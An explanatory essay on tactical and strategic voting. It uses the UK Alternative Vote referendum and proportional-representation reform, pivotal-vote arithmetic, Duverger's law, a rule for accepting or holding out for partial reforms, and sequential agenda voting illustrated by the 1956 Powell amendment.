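# Tactical and strategic voting: when supporting a short-term option serves a long-term goal

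## What is the difference between a tactical choice and a strategic aim in voting?

Tactical voting is voting for something other than one's favourite to get a better result. Most research on it concerns a single election with three or more candidates. The choice is harder when the vote is one of a series, because today's result may help or hinder something the voter wants in ten years. For example, a British voter might want proportional representation (PR), under which parties hold seats in parliament roughly in proportion to their votes. A referendum instead offers her first past the post (FPTP), which the House of Commons already uses, or the Alternative Vote (AV), in which voters rank the candidates. She wants neither. She can vote for AV because she finds it a little better, vote for FPTP because she fears that a small reform would reduce support for a large one, or not vote.

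The United Kingdom held this referendum in 2011, and AV lost. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a national commission on electoral reform in late September 2026, but two months later the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Fair Elections was still waiting for the commission to launch (*The PM’s National Commission announcement, and what has happened since then*, 2026). Martin and Symonds (2026), in *Inside Andy Burnham's Plan To Change Britain's Voting System*, expect the issue to split Labour's MPs.

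### The three voting systems

Under first-past-the-post (FPTP), each district, or constituency, elects one member. Each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

AV keeps single-member districts but changes the ballot paper and the count. Voters rank the candidates. If nobody has more than half of the first preferences, the last-placed candidate drops out and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next candidate marked on it. This repeats until somebody has a majority.

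The United Kingdom already uses three forms of PR, according to the Institute for Government's *Electoral systems across the UK*. Wales fills six-member constituencies from party lists. Scotland elects 73 members by FPTP and adds 56 regional members to bring the parties' seat totals closer to their shares of the vote. Northern Ireland uses the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, as under AV, but each constituency has five seats and the quota for winning one is just over a sixth of the votes. If there were only one seat, the quota would be a bare majority and the count would work the same way as AV. A supporter of the Northern Irish system therefore has some reason to see AV as a partial step towards it.

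Measured by seats, though, moving from FPTP to AV may bring a country no closer to proportionality. Wright (2026), in *The difference between proportional and preferential voting systems*, compares the latest general elections in Australia, which uses AV for its lower house, and the United Kingdom, which uses FPTP. The Australian Labor Party won about 63% of the seats on 34.6% of first preferences, while the British Labour Party won 63% of the seats on 34% of the vote in 2024. Wright works for the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for PR, and two elections prove little about how the systems perform on average, but the comparison shows why somebody who cares about proportionality might be indifferent to AV.

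### Sincere and tactical votes

A sincere vote is a vote for the option one likes best among those on the ballot. PR is not on the referendum ballot, so our voter cannot vote sincerely for it. If she prefers AV to FPTP, her sincere vote is for AV.

A tactical vote is a vote for something other than one's favourite, cast to get a better result in the vote at hand. Myatt (2007), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, quotes Stephen Fisher's definition of a tactical voter as someone who chooses a party that she thinks has a better chance of winning than the one she prefers, "to best influence who wins in the constituency". This definition requires both a behaviour (leaving one's first choice) and a motive (affecting who wins), so somebody who deserts her party because its candidate insulted her is not voting tactically. In *Definition and measurement of tactical voting* (2004), Fisher argued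 for resting the definition mainly on these two criteria, since the situations in which a tactical vote can be optimal are broader and less well defined than earlier writers had realised.

Eggers and Vivyan (2018), in *Who votes more strategically?*, define a tactical vote as a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite when that is the best vote available, regardless of the voter's motive. They leave motive out because a vote has the same effect whether the voter reasoned it out, followed a rule of thumb or did what a friend told her. Their definition is sensible for measuring who gets the results they want, but judging whether a choice was rational requires considering motive, because a voter can cast the right ballot for bad reasons.

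### The pivotal-vote comparison

A single vote can change who wins an election only when two candidates are tied for the lead or within one vote of each other. A vote that does so is called pivotal. The standard way to decide whether a tactical vote is worth casting is to multiply the probability of each possible tie by how much the voter cares which of the two candidates wins, add up the results for each way she could vote, and compare the totals.

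*From strategic voters to strategic options* (Fieldhouse and Fisher, 2026; this is Justin Fisher, a different political scientist) describes a voter called Mary, who rates the Greens 10 out of 10, Labour 7 and the Conservatives 2. She thinks Labour and the Conservatives are the real contenders in her constituency and gives the Greens very little chance. Suppose she puts the probability of a Labour–Conservative tie at 100 in a million, and that of each of the two ties involving the Greens at 2 in a million.

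| Tie for the lead | Chance, per million | Value of a Green vote | Value of a Labour vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and Conservative | 100 | 0 | 100 × (7 − 2) = 500 |
| Green and Conservative | 2 | 2 × (10 − 2) = 16 | 0 |
| Green and Labour | 2 | 2 × (10 − 7) = 6 | 2 × (7 − 10) = −6 |
| Total | | 22 | 494 |

Voting Labour is worth more than twenty times as much to her as voting Green, although she prefers the Greens. The entry in the third row is negative because she might help Labour beat the Greens. If the Greens were stronger locally, that entry and the two under the Green vote would grow in size, and at some point she should go back to voting sincerely.

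*Tactical Coordination in Plurality Electoral Systems* (Myatt and Fisher, 2002) leaves out ties between the two challengers, which gives a simpler rule. Mary gains 8 points if the Greens beat the Conservatives and 5 if Labour does, so she should vote Labour whenever a Labour–Conservative tie is more than 1.6 times (8/5) as likely as a Green–Conservative tie.

All these probabilities are minute. Mary's advantage from voting Labour is less than a two-thousandth of a point on a ten-point scale, and real incentives are about as small. Fieldhouse and Fisher note that the largest Eggers and Vivyan estimated across three British elections was 0.0008. Myatt and Fisher concede that a gain of this size cannot explain why anyone goes to the polling station. But once Mary is there, the effort of the trip no longer matters, and her vote should depend on how likely one tie is *relative* to another.

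The table also treats other voters' behaviour as fixed, although they are making similar calculations. In the Folkestone and Hythe constituency in 1997, the Conservative won with 39% of the vote, against 27% for the Liberal Democrat and 25% for Labour. To win, one challenger would have needed about three quarters of their combined 52%, but their voters split almost evenly. In Enfield Southgate, a challenger needed about the same share, and Labour won the seat with 80% of the challengers' combined vote.

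Myatt and Fisher argue that tactical voting can make further tactical voting less attractive, though one might expect the reverse, when voters have only private hints about which challenger is ahead. If everyone else votes sincerely, a challenger needs the true support of 75% of anti-Conservative voters to draw level. 75% support for Labour is very different from 75% support for the Liberal Democrats, so a voter's hints will usually make one look much more likely than the other. If others are already switching, a small true lead (55%, say) may be enough to bring a challenger level. The two possibilities are then harder to tell apart, the odds move towards even, and a cautious voter has more reason to stay with her favourite. The Folkestone result is therefore compatible with voters who were reasoning quite well.

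This behaviour is common, whatever the voters' motives. Fieldhouse and Fisher used survey data on four British general elections to count votes for a "strategic option", roughly a party that is not the voter's favourite but that she thinks has a better chance of beating one she likes less. They found that 10.9% of all votes were of this kind, and that the share rose from 6.5% in 2015 to 14.7% in 2024. Nearly half of the people who voted this way preferred the Greens. The count is based on how voters ranked the parties and their chances, so it includes some people with no tactical motive. Only 36.4% of those who chose a strategic option explained their vote by saying that they preferred another party with no chance of winning locally, and many said that the party they had voted for was the best one.

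Changing the voting system would not remove the problem. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that a voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting her preferences under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, allows at least three possible outcomes, and doesn't let one voter dictate the result.

### Two time horizons

Political scientists mostly use "tactical" and "strategic" as synonyms. Myatt writes that the literature "does not distinguish" between them, and Myatt and Fisher describe "tactical voting" as the British term and "strategic voting" as the American one. Here, the two words refer to different time horizons. A tactical choice concerns the present vote, while a strategic aim is the outcome a voter wants after a series of decisions that includes that vote.

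The usual vocabulary doesn't accommodate that second idea well. Eggers and Vivyan call a voter "purely strategic" if she votes tactically whenever this improves the expected result of the present election and sincerely otherwise. They list concern for later elections, along with self-expression and mistaken beliefs, among the reasons people depart from purely strategic voting. Fieldhouse and Fisher likewise exclude votes that build a party's "future credibility" from the narrow definition. On this usage, a Green supporter who votes Green in a hopeless seat to make the party a contender next time is less strategic than a neighbour who switches to Labour and never thinks about next time. This usage works in a study of one election, but it would be confusing in a discussion of reforms that take decades.

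Whether a vote is sincere is a separate question from whether it serves the voter's long-run aim. Suppose Tom wants his book club to read *War and Peace* some winter. This month the members are choosing between a thriller, a celebrity memoir he can't stand, and a Tolstoy novella, his favourite of the three.

| | Helps the long-run aim | Harms the long-run aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere vote now** | Tom votes for the novella. It wins, people enjoy it, and somebody suggests a longer Tolstoy. | Tom votes for the novella. It wins, half the members give up by page forty, and the club swears off Russian books. |
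| **Insincere vote now** | The novella has no chance, so Tom votes for the thriller to stop the memoir. The thriller wins, and two keen readers who were about to quit the club stay in it. | Tom votes for the thriller to stop the memoir. The thriller wins, and the organiser decides that thrillers are what the club wants and books them for the year. |

Tom does the same thing in both cells of each row. In the bottom row, his tactical vote succeeds both times because the memoir loses, but in one case it also prevents what he was hoping for. To know which column he is in, he has to predict how the other members will react to the result, which the pivotal-vote comparison doesn't cover.

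The referendum is a purer case than the book club because it has only two options. Myatt points out that when there are two candidates, a voter should simply vote for her favourite. She has no weaker contender to desert, so she cannot vote tactically. If the PR supporter prefers AV to FPTP but votes for FPTP, she makes today's result worse by her own standards, and only an expectation about later votes could justify that.

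A voter who wants proportional representation might say she "really" prefers first-past-the-post, because keeping it will bring proportional representation sooner. This confuses her tactical choice with her strategic aim. If expected consequences at later votes count towards what a person likes best, nearly every considered vote becomes sincere and the word "sincere" stops being useful. It is better to rank the options by what each would be worth if it stayed in force and led to nothing else, and to treat beliefs about what would follow separately.

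Those beliefs are hard to form, and much of the evidence is anecdotal. Burnham, for example, traces his support for reform to his 2017 campaign for mayor of Greater Manchester, when voters could mark a first and a second choice. This gave him a reason to knock on the doors of Liberal Democrats and Greens and ask for their second preference. He remembers this as "a proportional system", but Wright points out that it was a preferential one, and so closer to AV than to the PR that Burnham now says he wants for Westminster. This is one politician's recollection about one office, but it describes how a modest reform could create support for a larger one. A PR supporter who thinks this is common will vote for AV. Another with the same ranking of the three systems may vote to keep FPTP because they expect politicians to treat AV as the final reform.

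## By what standard is a vote rational when its effects come later?

Two supporters of PR can vote opposite ways on AV, and whether either is making a mistake depends on the standard used to judge a vote. One standard counts only the result of the present vote. Another also counts every later effect, including any effect on whether PR is ever adopted. Under a third, a vote can be rational because it expresses what the voter values, even if it has no effect.

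### Counting only the present result

Downs (1957) gave the classic statement of the present-result standard in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. His voter compares the benefits she expects from each party if it governs until the next election, and votes for the party that offers more. The benefits can include the welfare of other people. Because she can only guess how either party would govern, Downs thinks she should mostly compare what the government has just done, which is at least a fact, with what the opposition would have done in its place, and then correct for any trend.

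Similar reasoning supports ignoring distant effects altogether. A voter usually knows something about what a party will do in the next few years but very little about what politicians will offer her in twenty. She will also get to vote again, so she can enjoy the smaller improvement now and support something better if it comes up later.

But Downs also wrote that "every election is a signaling device as well as a government selector". Even if two parties have identical platforms and records, it matters which one wins, because a re-elected government takes its victory as a mandate to carry on, while a victorious opposition takes it as an instruction to change something. A voter who is doing badly may therefore gamble on change, and one who is doing well should vote against it.

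This signal is crude. With two parties it has only two values, it depends entirely on who wins, and it matters to the voter because of what the winner does before the next election. But if politicians interpret election results, they will interpret referendum results too, and their interpretation may affect whether they ever offer another referendum. It is hard to accept the signal but insist that its effects stop after five years. Downs apparently didn't insist on this, since he allowed for voting for a small party to give it a better chance next time, according to Wikisum's *Downs*, which is anonymous graduate students' notes on the book.

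The election period is also an awkward unit for a referendum on the voting system, because the result stays in force until somebody changes it. If AV had won in 2011, Britain might have used it for decades. A sensible version of the present-result standard would count all those decades and exclude only the result's effect on later decisions about the voting system.

### What Duverger's law assumes about voters

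The present-result standard has worked well as a simplifying assumption, most famously in explaining Duverger's law. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that FPTP favours a two-party system. Tactical voting is part of the explanation. Cox (2008), in *Electoral Institutions and Political Competition*, describes a race in which A and B have 40% each and C has 20%. If C's supporters all move to whichever of A and B they prefer, the three-way race becomes a two-way race. More generally, Cox argues that when each voter has one vote and a district has M seats, no more than M + 1 candidates or lists should be in serious contention. FPTP has one seat per district, so the limit is two.

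This works only if voters are of a certain kind. Cox (1997), in *Some concluding comments on strategic voting*, a chapter of his book *Making Votes Count*, notes that several key assumptions about voters must hold for strategic voting to have a strong effect. Wikisum's *Cox*, from the same archive of student notes, lists them:

- Not too many voters can be indifferent between the candidates other than their favourite, since they would gain nothing by switching.
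- There can't be a certain winner.
- Everybody has to know which candidates are trailing.
- Voters must have only short-term motivations.

Voters who meet the last condition are usually called "short-term instrumentally rational". Myatt and Fisher (2002), in *Everything Is Uncertain and Uncertainty Is Everything*, define them as voters who will definitely turn out and whose only concern is which candidate takes their own constituency this time.

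The prediction of Duverger's law depends on voters being motivated by short-term results. The student notes cite supporters of Ross Perot, a businessman who ran for US president in the 1990s, as people who did not meet this condition, because they backed a sure loser to build support for the future. They are an exception to the law, but the law does not imply that they were irrational. Cox's later chapter similarly describes research on the long-term policy benefits of refusing to coordinate. According to the chapter, studies of third-party movements typically find people with strong policy preferences who refuse alliances even when these would win them more seats now.

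Cox reports that the M + 1 rule fits the United States, Japan, Taiwan and India and fails in Canada and Papua New Guinea, and that the rule's preconditions did not all hold in any of the places where it failed. This is encouraging but not decisive, because with four or more preconditions, a researcher can often find one that didn't hold. Cox also says it remains unclear how much of the rule's success is due to voters rather than to politicians and donors who coordinate before polling day.

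### Counting every later effect

If it is reasonable to desert the Greens to prevent a Conservative victory today, then preventing one in five years should presumably count for something too. A person may care somewhat less about later benefits, and a discount factor (the weight given to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now) can represent this. But no ordinary discount factor is high for the first five years and then zero. Someone who ignored predictable later consequences when choosing a job or a house would seem careless.

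Later effects depend on other people's decisions. The PR supporter who votes against AV needs politicians to notice the result, conclude that the public wants something bolder, and then offer it. A communicative vote, which is meant to tell parties something, also depends on how they respond. *Why Vote For Losers?* (Castanheira, 2003) presents a model in which such votes can move mainstream parties. Each extra decision makes the prediction less certain, which is a reason to give the later effects modest probabilities rather than ignore them. Those probabilities might still favour either ballot.

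### Voting as expression

Costas Panayotakis, writing for the political science blog The Loop, would not judge a vote by its effects, because no individual vote can realistically be expected to decide a large election. Even in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes, one Green voter switching to Gore would not have changed the result. He calls an individual's attempt to vote tactically "a fool's errand" and considers it more rational to treat a vote as an expression of one's values and priorities.

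The strength of this view is that it requires no predictions. A voter who expresses her support for PR doesn't have to be right about what Parliament will do in 2040. The view also gives people a stronger reason to vote than the tiny chance of deciding the result. Salka (2017) adds that if people don't turn out in order to decide the result, it is odd to assume that they choose a candidate for that reason.

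For Mary, the Green supporter from the pivotal-vote comparison, voting Labour was worth less than a two-thousandth of a point more than voting Green. If expressing her support for the Greens gives her even a thousandth of a point of satisfaction, that outweighs the difference and she should vote Green. Becker and Mulligan, in *Is Voting Rational or Instrumental?*, call preferences about how to vote "fragile" and treat this as a basic implication of the fact that one vote hardly ever matters.

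The first of two good replies is that the argument from tiny chances does not favour sincere votes over tactical ones. Alvarez and Kiewiet point out in *Rationality and Rationalistic Choice in the California Recall* that declining to vote tactically is just as inconsequential as voting tactically. The argument therefore removes the same kind of reason for voting Green as for voting Labour. Mary then needs some positive reason to prefer expression, and a person who gets her satisfaction from helping to stop the Conservatives will express herself by voting Labour.

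The other reply is that the stakes may be much larger than Mary's ten-point scale suggests. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argue that for people who care about others' well-being, the expected value of voting is roughly independent of the size of the electorate. In a country ten times as large, a vote is about a tenth as likely to be decisive, but the result affects ten times as many people. If a voter believes that PR would make sixty million people slightly better off, a thousandth of a point of private satisfaction carries little weight in the decision.

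The expressive standard also gives little guidance in the AV referendum, because PR isn't on the ballot. A vote for AV might express dislike of FPTP, a vote for FPTP might express contempt for a feeble offer, and a spoiled ballot might express a demand for something better. Panayotakis's own example is just as open. A voter to the left of the Democrats in 2000 might have voted Green, or might have stayed at home to show disapproval of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, for risking a Bush victory. And if she wants the Democrats or anyone else to respond to her choice, she is no longer voting expressively, because she wants an effect and her vote fails if nobody notices it.

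None of the three standards describes how people behave very well. Bouton and Ogden write that the facts do not support treating voters as purely expressive, though they add that many researchers don't consider the pivotal-voter model clearly better. Alvarez and Kiewiet surveyed 1,500 registered voters shortly before California's 2003 recall election, which asked whether to remove Governor Gray Davis and, on the same ballot, who should replace him. Only 3.3% contradicted themselves when asked to compare the four main candidates in pairs. Some people who preferred another candidate still voted to keep Davis. If they had been thinking ahead, they should have done this more often when somebody they liked even less had a good chance of replacing him, but Alvarez and Kiewiet found no sign of this. People's votes on the recall depended simply on how highly they ranked Davis. The researchers suspect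 that voters' choices may not involve probabilities at all.

That is a reason to doubt that many voters weigh consequences ten years away. But people may be bad at a calculation that would still help them, and the calculation for a partial reform takes few steps.

### A rule for accepting or holding out

On a scale where the status quo is worth 0 and the full reform is worth 1, the partial reform has some value *v*, counting only what it is worth in itself. A voter can find her *v* by imagining a choice between the partial reform for certain and a lottery that gives the full reform with some probability and the status quo otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of full reform is 30%, her *v* is 0.3.

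Two probabilities represent the later effects. Let *q*1 be the chance that the full reform follows if voters accept the partial one, and *q*0 the chance that it follows if they refuse. Acceptance brings 1 with probability *q*1 and *v* otherwise. Its expected value is

*q*1 + (1 − *q*1)*v*, which equals *v* + (1 − *v*)*q*1.

Refusal brings 1 with probability *q*0 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is just *q*0. She should accept if

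***v* + (1 − *v*)*q*1 > *q*0.**

If a voter values AV at 0.3 and puts the chance of later moving from AV to PR, *q*1, at 5%, accepting AV is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 to her. She should hold out only if she thinks refusing AV gives PR a chance above 33.5%. A voter who cares almost only about proportionality might value AV at 0.05. With the same *q*1, accepting AV is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 to her, so she should hold out if she thinks refusing it gives PR a chance above 9.75%.

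| Holding out is better if *q*0 is above: | *q*1 = 0 | *q*1 = 5% | *q*1 = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***v* = 0.3** | 30% | 33.5% | 44% |
| ***v* = 0.05** | 5% | 9.75% | 24% |

Suppose both voters put *q*0 at 20% and *q*1 at 5%. They want the same full reform and agree completely about politics, including that AV would make PR less likely. The voter with *v* = 0.3 should still accept AV and the other should refuse it, and neither would be confused or disloyal to the cause.

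A partial reform can be worth accepting even if it makes the full reform less likely. Under the rule, refusal is better only if *q*0 − *q*1 is greater than *v*(1 − *q*1). For the voter with *v* = 0.3, accepting AV would have to lower the chance of PR by more than 28.5 percentage points to justify refusal, and for the voter with *v* = 0.05, by more than 4.75 points. A partial reform that is slightly worse than the status quo can also be worth accepting if it raises the chance of the full reform enough. With *v* = −0.1 and *q*1 = 20%, acceptance is worth 0.12, which beats refusal if *q*0 is below 12%.

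If the present vote does not affect later decisions, *q*1 and *q*0 are equal, and the rule reduces to accepting whenever *v* is above zero. The present-result standard then gives the right answer, so the two standards can disagree only if the vote changes the chance of the full reform.

The rule ignores delay, since it gives the full reform a value of 1 whether it arrives next year or in 2050. It also ignores what the partial reform is worth while people wait for the full one. Both omissions favour holding out. Suppose the full reform, if it comes, takes twenty years on either path, and the voter's discount factor is 0.97 a year. The full reform is then worth 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 0.54. Accepting gives her *v* in the meantime, while refusing gives her nothing. For the voter with *v* = 0.3 and *q*1 = 5%, the chance of full reform needed to justify holding out rises from 33.5% to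 about 59%. For the voter with *v* = 0.05, it rises only from 9.75% to about 14%, because the partial reform is worth little to her during the wait.

The third omission is the risk that a later parliament might repeal either reform. If both are equally likely to be repealed, every value in the rule shrinks in the same proportion and the comparison doesn't change. If the partial reform is more fragile, perhaps because nobody supports it strongly enough to defend it, *v* should be lower and holding out looks better. If the full reform is more fragile, *v* should be higher and holding out looks worse.

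### When the chance of being pivotal cancels out

So far the voter has been choosing as if she decided the referendum alone. In fact her vote changes the result with some tiny probability *p*. The expected gain from voting for AV instead of against it is therefore

*p* × [*v* + (1 − *v*)*q*1 − *q*0].

Because *p* multiplies the value of accepting and the value of refusing alike, it makes the gain very small but can't turn a positive gain negative. Myatt and Fisher can therefore say that a voter who cares about results should in effect assume she is pivotal. As in Mary's case, *p* still affects whether the trip to the polling station is worthwhile, but not the choice she makes there. *Five Types of Answer and a Suggestion* (2005) calls this position the "marginalist" solution.

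The estimates of *q*1 and *q*0 have to be the chances of PR after AV wins or loses *by a single vote*, because a vote is pivotal only if the result is practically a tie. A reformer who says that defeat would end discussion of the subject for a generation may be thinking of a landslide, but a defeat by one vote might well bring calls for another referendum. Even if a landslide is much more likely, its consequences don't belong in the estimates, because one vote couldn't have prevented it.

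*p* does not cancel for effects that run through the size of the vote. Politicians may respond differently to 45% support for AV than to 32%, even though AV loses both times. *Voting as communicating* considers elections in which every vote moves policy a little, so that a vote for an extreme party can influence the winner even when that party loses. In that situation the standard pivotal calculation no longer applies. A complete calculation for the referendum would add the two kinds of effect:

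*p* × [*v* + (1 − *v*)*q*1 − *q*0] + *m*,

where *m* is the value of one more vote for AV when the winner stays the same.

Both terms are tiny, so only their relative size matters. The voter with *v* = 0.05 who puts *q*1 at 5% and *q*0 at 20% would refuse AV if she alone decided, because acceptance is worth 0.0975 and refusal 0.2. Suppose her chance of being pivotal is one in ten million. The first term is then about −10 billionths. Suppose also that 200,000 more votes for AV, win or lose, would raise the chance of PR by 0.3 percentage points by showing that voters want change. Each of those votes is worth 15 billionths on average. This outweighs the first term, so she should vote for AV even though she hopes it narrowly loses.

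This follows from numbers that aren't absurd, though it sounds perverse. If the polls show AV heading for a heavy defeat, *p* falls towards zero and her ballot can affect almost nothing except the size of the vote. But *m* is even harder to estimate than *q*0, and it could be negative if a large vote for AV persuaded politicians that AV was what reformers wanted.

### Judging other people's votes

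Voters can cast the same ballot for very different reasons. Someone who votes against AV may like FPTP best, or she may want PR and think that rejecting AV will bring it sooner. She may also want to embarrass the politician who proposed the referendum, or to send a message without a particular audience in mind. Nobody can tell from the ballot which reason she had or whether she reasoned well.

W. E. B. Du Bois, the sociologist and civil rights leader, gave an unusually full account of his reasons for voting as he did in The Nation's *I Won't Vote* (1956). He wrote that since 1889 his plan, in theory, had been to back a third party "even when its chances were hopeless" if he was happy with neither main party, and to choose the lesser evil if no third party was standing. But he limited this plan according to how the candidates treated Black Americans. In 1912 he wanted to support Theodore Roosevelt's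 new party, but its convention dodged the issue of their treatment, so he tried to help elect the Democrat Woodrow Wilson. Without his explanation, his support for Wilson might have looked like that of a loyal Democrat or a tactical voter deserting a weaker favourite, though he was neither.

Explanations after the fact are too easy to find. As long as *v* and *q*1 are below 1, some value of *q*0 justifies holding out, and a voter who has already refused a partial reform can always report that value. If Alvarez and Kiewiet are right that voters may not use probabilities at all, she may only come up with the number when somebody asks.

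A distant goal makes this easier, because almost anything becomes likely if one waits long enough. Suppose that PR has a 10% chance of arriving in each decade after AV is refused and a 5% chance in each decade after AV is accepted. With *v* = 0.3 and a horizon of ten years, refusing AV is clearly wrong, because acceptance is worth 0.335 and refusal 0.1. Accepting AV is still better over fifty years. The chance of PR rises to 41% after a refusal, but it also rises from 5% to 23% after an acceptance, which makes acceptance worth about 0.46. A defender of refusal who compares the 41% with the earlier figure of 0.335 has lengthened the horizon for refusal only.

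If she extends the horizon to a century for both options, refusal wins by 0.65 to 0.58. This depends on giving PR in 2110 the same weight as PR next year. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, acceptance is worth about 0.39 and refusal about 0.22, even with no end date. So a long horizon can be an honest reason for holding out, but only for someone who really is that patient about voting systems. If her patience appears only when she needs to defend a vote, there is reason to doubt it.

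To make such a defence testable, the voter has to say before the results come in what counts as the full reform, how likely she thinks it is on each path, and by what date. She would also name earlier signs to look for. If refusing AV is supposed to lead to PR by making politicians offer something bolder, within a few years a major party should adopt PR, or support for it should rise among people who voted against AV. If reformers instead stop campaigning and politicians declare the question closed, she should lower her estimate of *q*0. She should also be able to describe a partial reform she would have accepted, because if she would refuse every possible offer, her decision doesn't depend on *v*, *q*1 or *q*0, whatever values she gives them.

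One failed forecast would prove little, since something with a 40% chance usually doesn't happen, but a record of many forecasts is more informative. If reformers held out for full reform in twenty comparable cases, giving it a 40% chance each time, they should have won it in about eight. If they won it in only two, anyone who makes the same forecast again needs to explain why the new case is different.

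## How should one vote when one vote leads to another?

With only two options on the ballot, a voter should normally back the one she prefers. This advice can fail if the winner then faces a second vote. Legislators often vote on an amendment to a bill and then on the bill itself, and adding an amendment they like may defeat a bill they support. They still have to predict the first vote's later effects, but only on one more vote by the same people, perhaps on the same day.

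Osborne's *Sequential pairwise voting* (2025) calls a series of two-way votes a binary agenda. Horan's *Agendas with Priority* describes agenda voting as ubiquitous in legislatures and credits Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969) with the idea of sophisticated voting. A sophisticated voter decides how to vote at each stage by working backwards from what will happen in later votes.

### Working backwards from the final vote

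Suppose a legislature contains three groups, none of which has a majority, so any two can outvote the third. The possible outcomes are an amended bill (A), the plain bill (B) or no bill (Q).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A | B | Q |
| **Group 2** | B | Q | A |
| **Group 3** | Q | A | B |

The legislature first chooses between A and B, and then between the winner and Q. If everyone votes sincerely, groups 1 and 3 pass the amendment. Groups 2 and 3 then reject the amended bill, because both prefer no bill. Group 1 votes for its favourite at every stage and ends up with its last choice.

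Backward induction starts from the final vote, where nothing follows and everyone may as well vote sincerely. In that vote, A would lose to Q, but B would beat Q with the support of groups 1 and 2. Choosing between A and B in the first vote therefore means choosing between no bill and the plain bill. Group 1 should vote for B, even though it prefers A, because it then gets its second choice instead of its last. Group 2 will also vote for B, so B wins both votes.

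For group 1, the plain bill (B) is a partial reform, the amended bill (A) is the full reform, and voting for A is holding out. Holding out can't succeed here, so accepting B is right if B is worth anything to the group. In a real legislature, neither bill's fate in the final vote would be certain. Suppose a member of group 1 values A at 1, B at 0.6 and Q at 0, and thinks B has a 90% chance of winning the final vote. Voting for B is then worth 0.54 to her, so she should vote for A only if she thinks it has more than a 54% chance of winning.

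The order of the votes matters a great deal:

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all work backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Q | Q | B |
| B against Q | A | A | Q |
| A against Q | B | B | A |

The option that enters last always wins if voters are sincere and never wins if they are sophisticated. In the bottom row, group 3 has to vote against its favourite, no bill (Q), because Q would then lose to B, the option group 3 likes least. A chair who can set the order can get any of the three results, provided she knows whether the voters are sincere or sophisticated, because the order she should pick depends on which they are.

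All this depends on strong assumptions. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* lists them for a similar model: voters know the order of the votes and each other's preferences, and they are all perfectly rational and know that the others are too. The agenda also has to end, which rules out an open-ended sequence in which each result becomes the next status quo.

The example also needs a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to Q, and Q to A. This can't happen if the options lie on a single line, such as from less to more spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The middle option is then nobody's last choice. Here each of the three options is some group's last choice, so they can't be arranged on such a line. When preferences fit on a line, Kleiner and Moldovanu show in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*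 that an agenda running from the extremes to the middle makes sincere voting at each stage an equilibrium, whatever voters believe about each other. A reformer facing such an agenda can safely vote for what she likes.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956, Time reported, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to spend $1.6 billion on 300,000 schoolrooms over four years. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated public schools two years earlier, and much of the South was resisting. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the Court's decisions. On 5 July the House adopted the amendment 225 to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). It then rejected the amended bill 224 to 194 (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006, *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*).

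The political scientist William Riker thought the three-group example had happened in real life, and Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells his account. Northern Democrats (group 1) wanted the amended bill but would have accepted the original. Southern Democrats (group 2) wanted money for schools but not on Powell's terms. Republicans (group 3) opposed federal aid but preferred the amended bill to the original because they supported integration.

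The totals are at least compatible with this. Since 225 members voted for the amendment and only 194 for the amended bill, at least 31 of Powell's supporters didn't vote for the bill once it contained his amendment. The northern Democrats needed few sophisticated votes to defeat the amendment, which would have lost by 208 to 209 if 17 of its supporters had voted against it. The real agenda was slightly longer than the model's, though. Voteview records that between the two votes, the House voted 262 to 158 against sending the bill back to committee to substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme.

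*The Powell Amendment*, an editorial from March 1956, warned northern Democrats that southern senators would block an amended bill even if it passed the House, and that Powell would probably kill school aid for that session. Adlai Stevenson, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, said in February that he did not favour such an amendment, according to a chronology from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

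But Powell also argued against the plain bill. According to the same editorial, he thought federal money would invite southern districts to get around the Court's ruling, and that segregated schools built now would be in the wrong places when desegregation came. Someone convinced by this might rank the options A, Q, B, with the plain bill last. Her vote for the amendment would be both sincere and sophisticated, because it would lead either to the bill she wanted or to no bill, and she preferred both to B. So a northern Democrat who helped sink the bill had not necessarily miscalculated.

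Powell did not always make this choice. In a 1961 Senate debate printed in the Congressional Record, Jacob Javits quoted Powell's reason for declining to offer such an amendment: "I am confident it will kill this legislation". By then Powell chaired the House committee responsible for education and presumably had more reason to want a bill to pass.

The Republicans' motives are also unclear. According to Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, Riker first argued that there was either a natural cycle or strategic voting by opponents of school aid. The vote on the amendment doesn't show which. A Republican who wanted no bill should have voted for A whether or not she liked desegregation, because A was going to lose and B might win. If group 3 ranked the options Q, B, A, there is no cycle, since majorities prefer the plain bill, B, to both alternatives. B still loses if group 3 votes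 insincerely for the amendment and group 1 votes for it sincerely. Riker later dropped the natural cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted.

Either way, the story holds only if a majority preferred the plain bill to no bill, and the House never voted on that question. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990), John Gilmour (2001) and Mackie all doubted whether most southern Democrats had supported the plain bill. If they hadn't, the bill might have lost even without the amendment. In that case, northern Democrats would have given up nothing by voting for the amendment.

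The best evidence for Riker's view comes from whip counts. Evans explains in *Whip Counts* that these are informal polls in which party leaders sort members from "yes" through "leaning yes" to "no", usually within days of a vote and almost never in public. Finocchiaro and Jenkins say that Evans and three colleagues found enough southern Democrats counted as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the unamended bill to have passed easily, and they regard this as solid support for Riker. It is certainly better evidence than guesses about preferences based on the votes on the amended bill. But members risk less by telling their leaders they are leaning towards yes than by voting yes, and a count of Democrats still requires an assumption about how Republicans would have voted.

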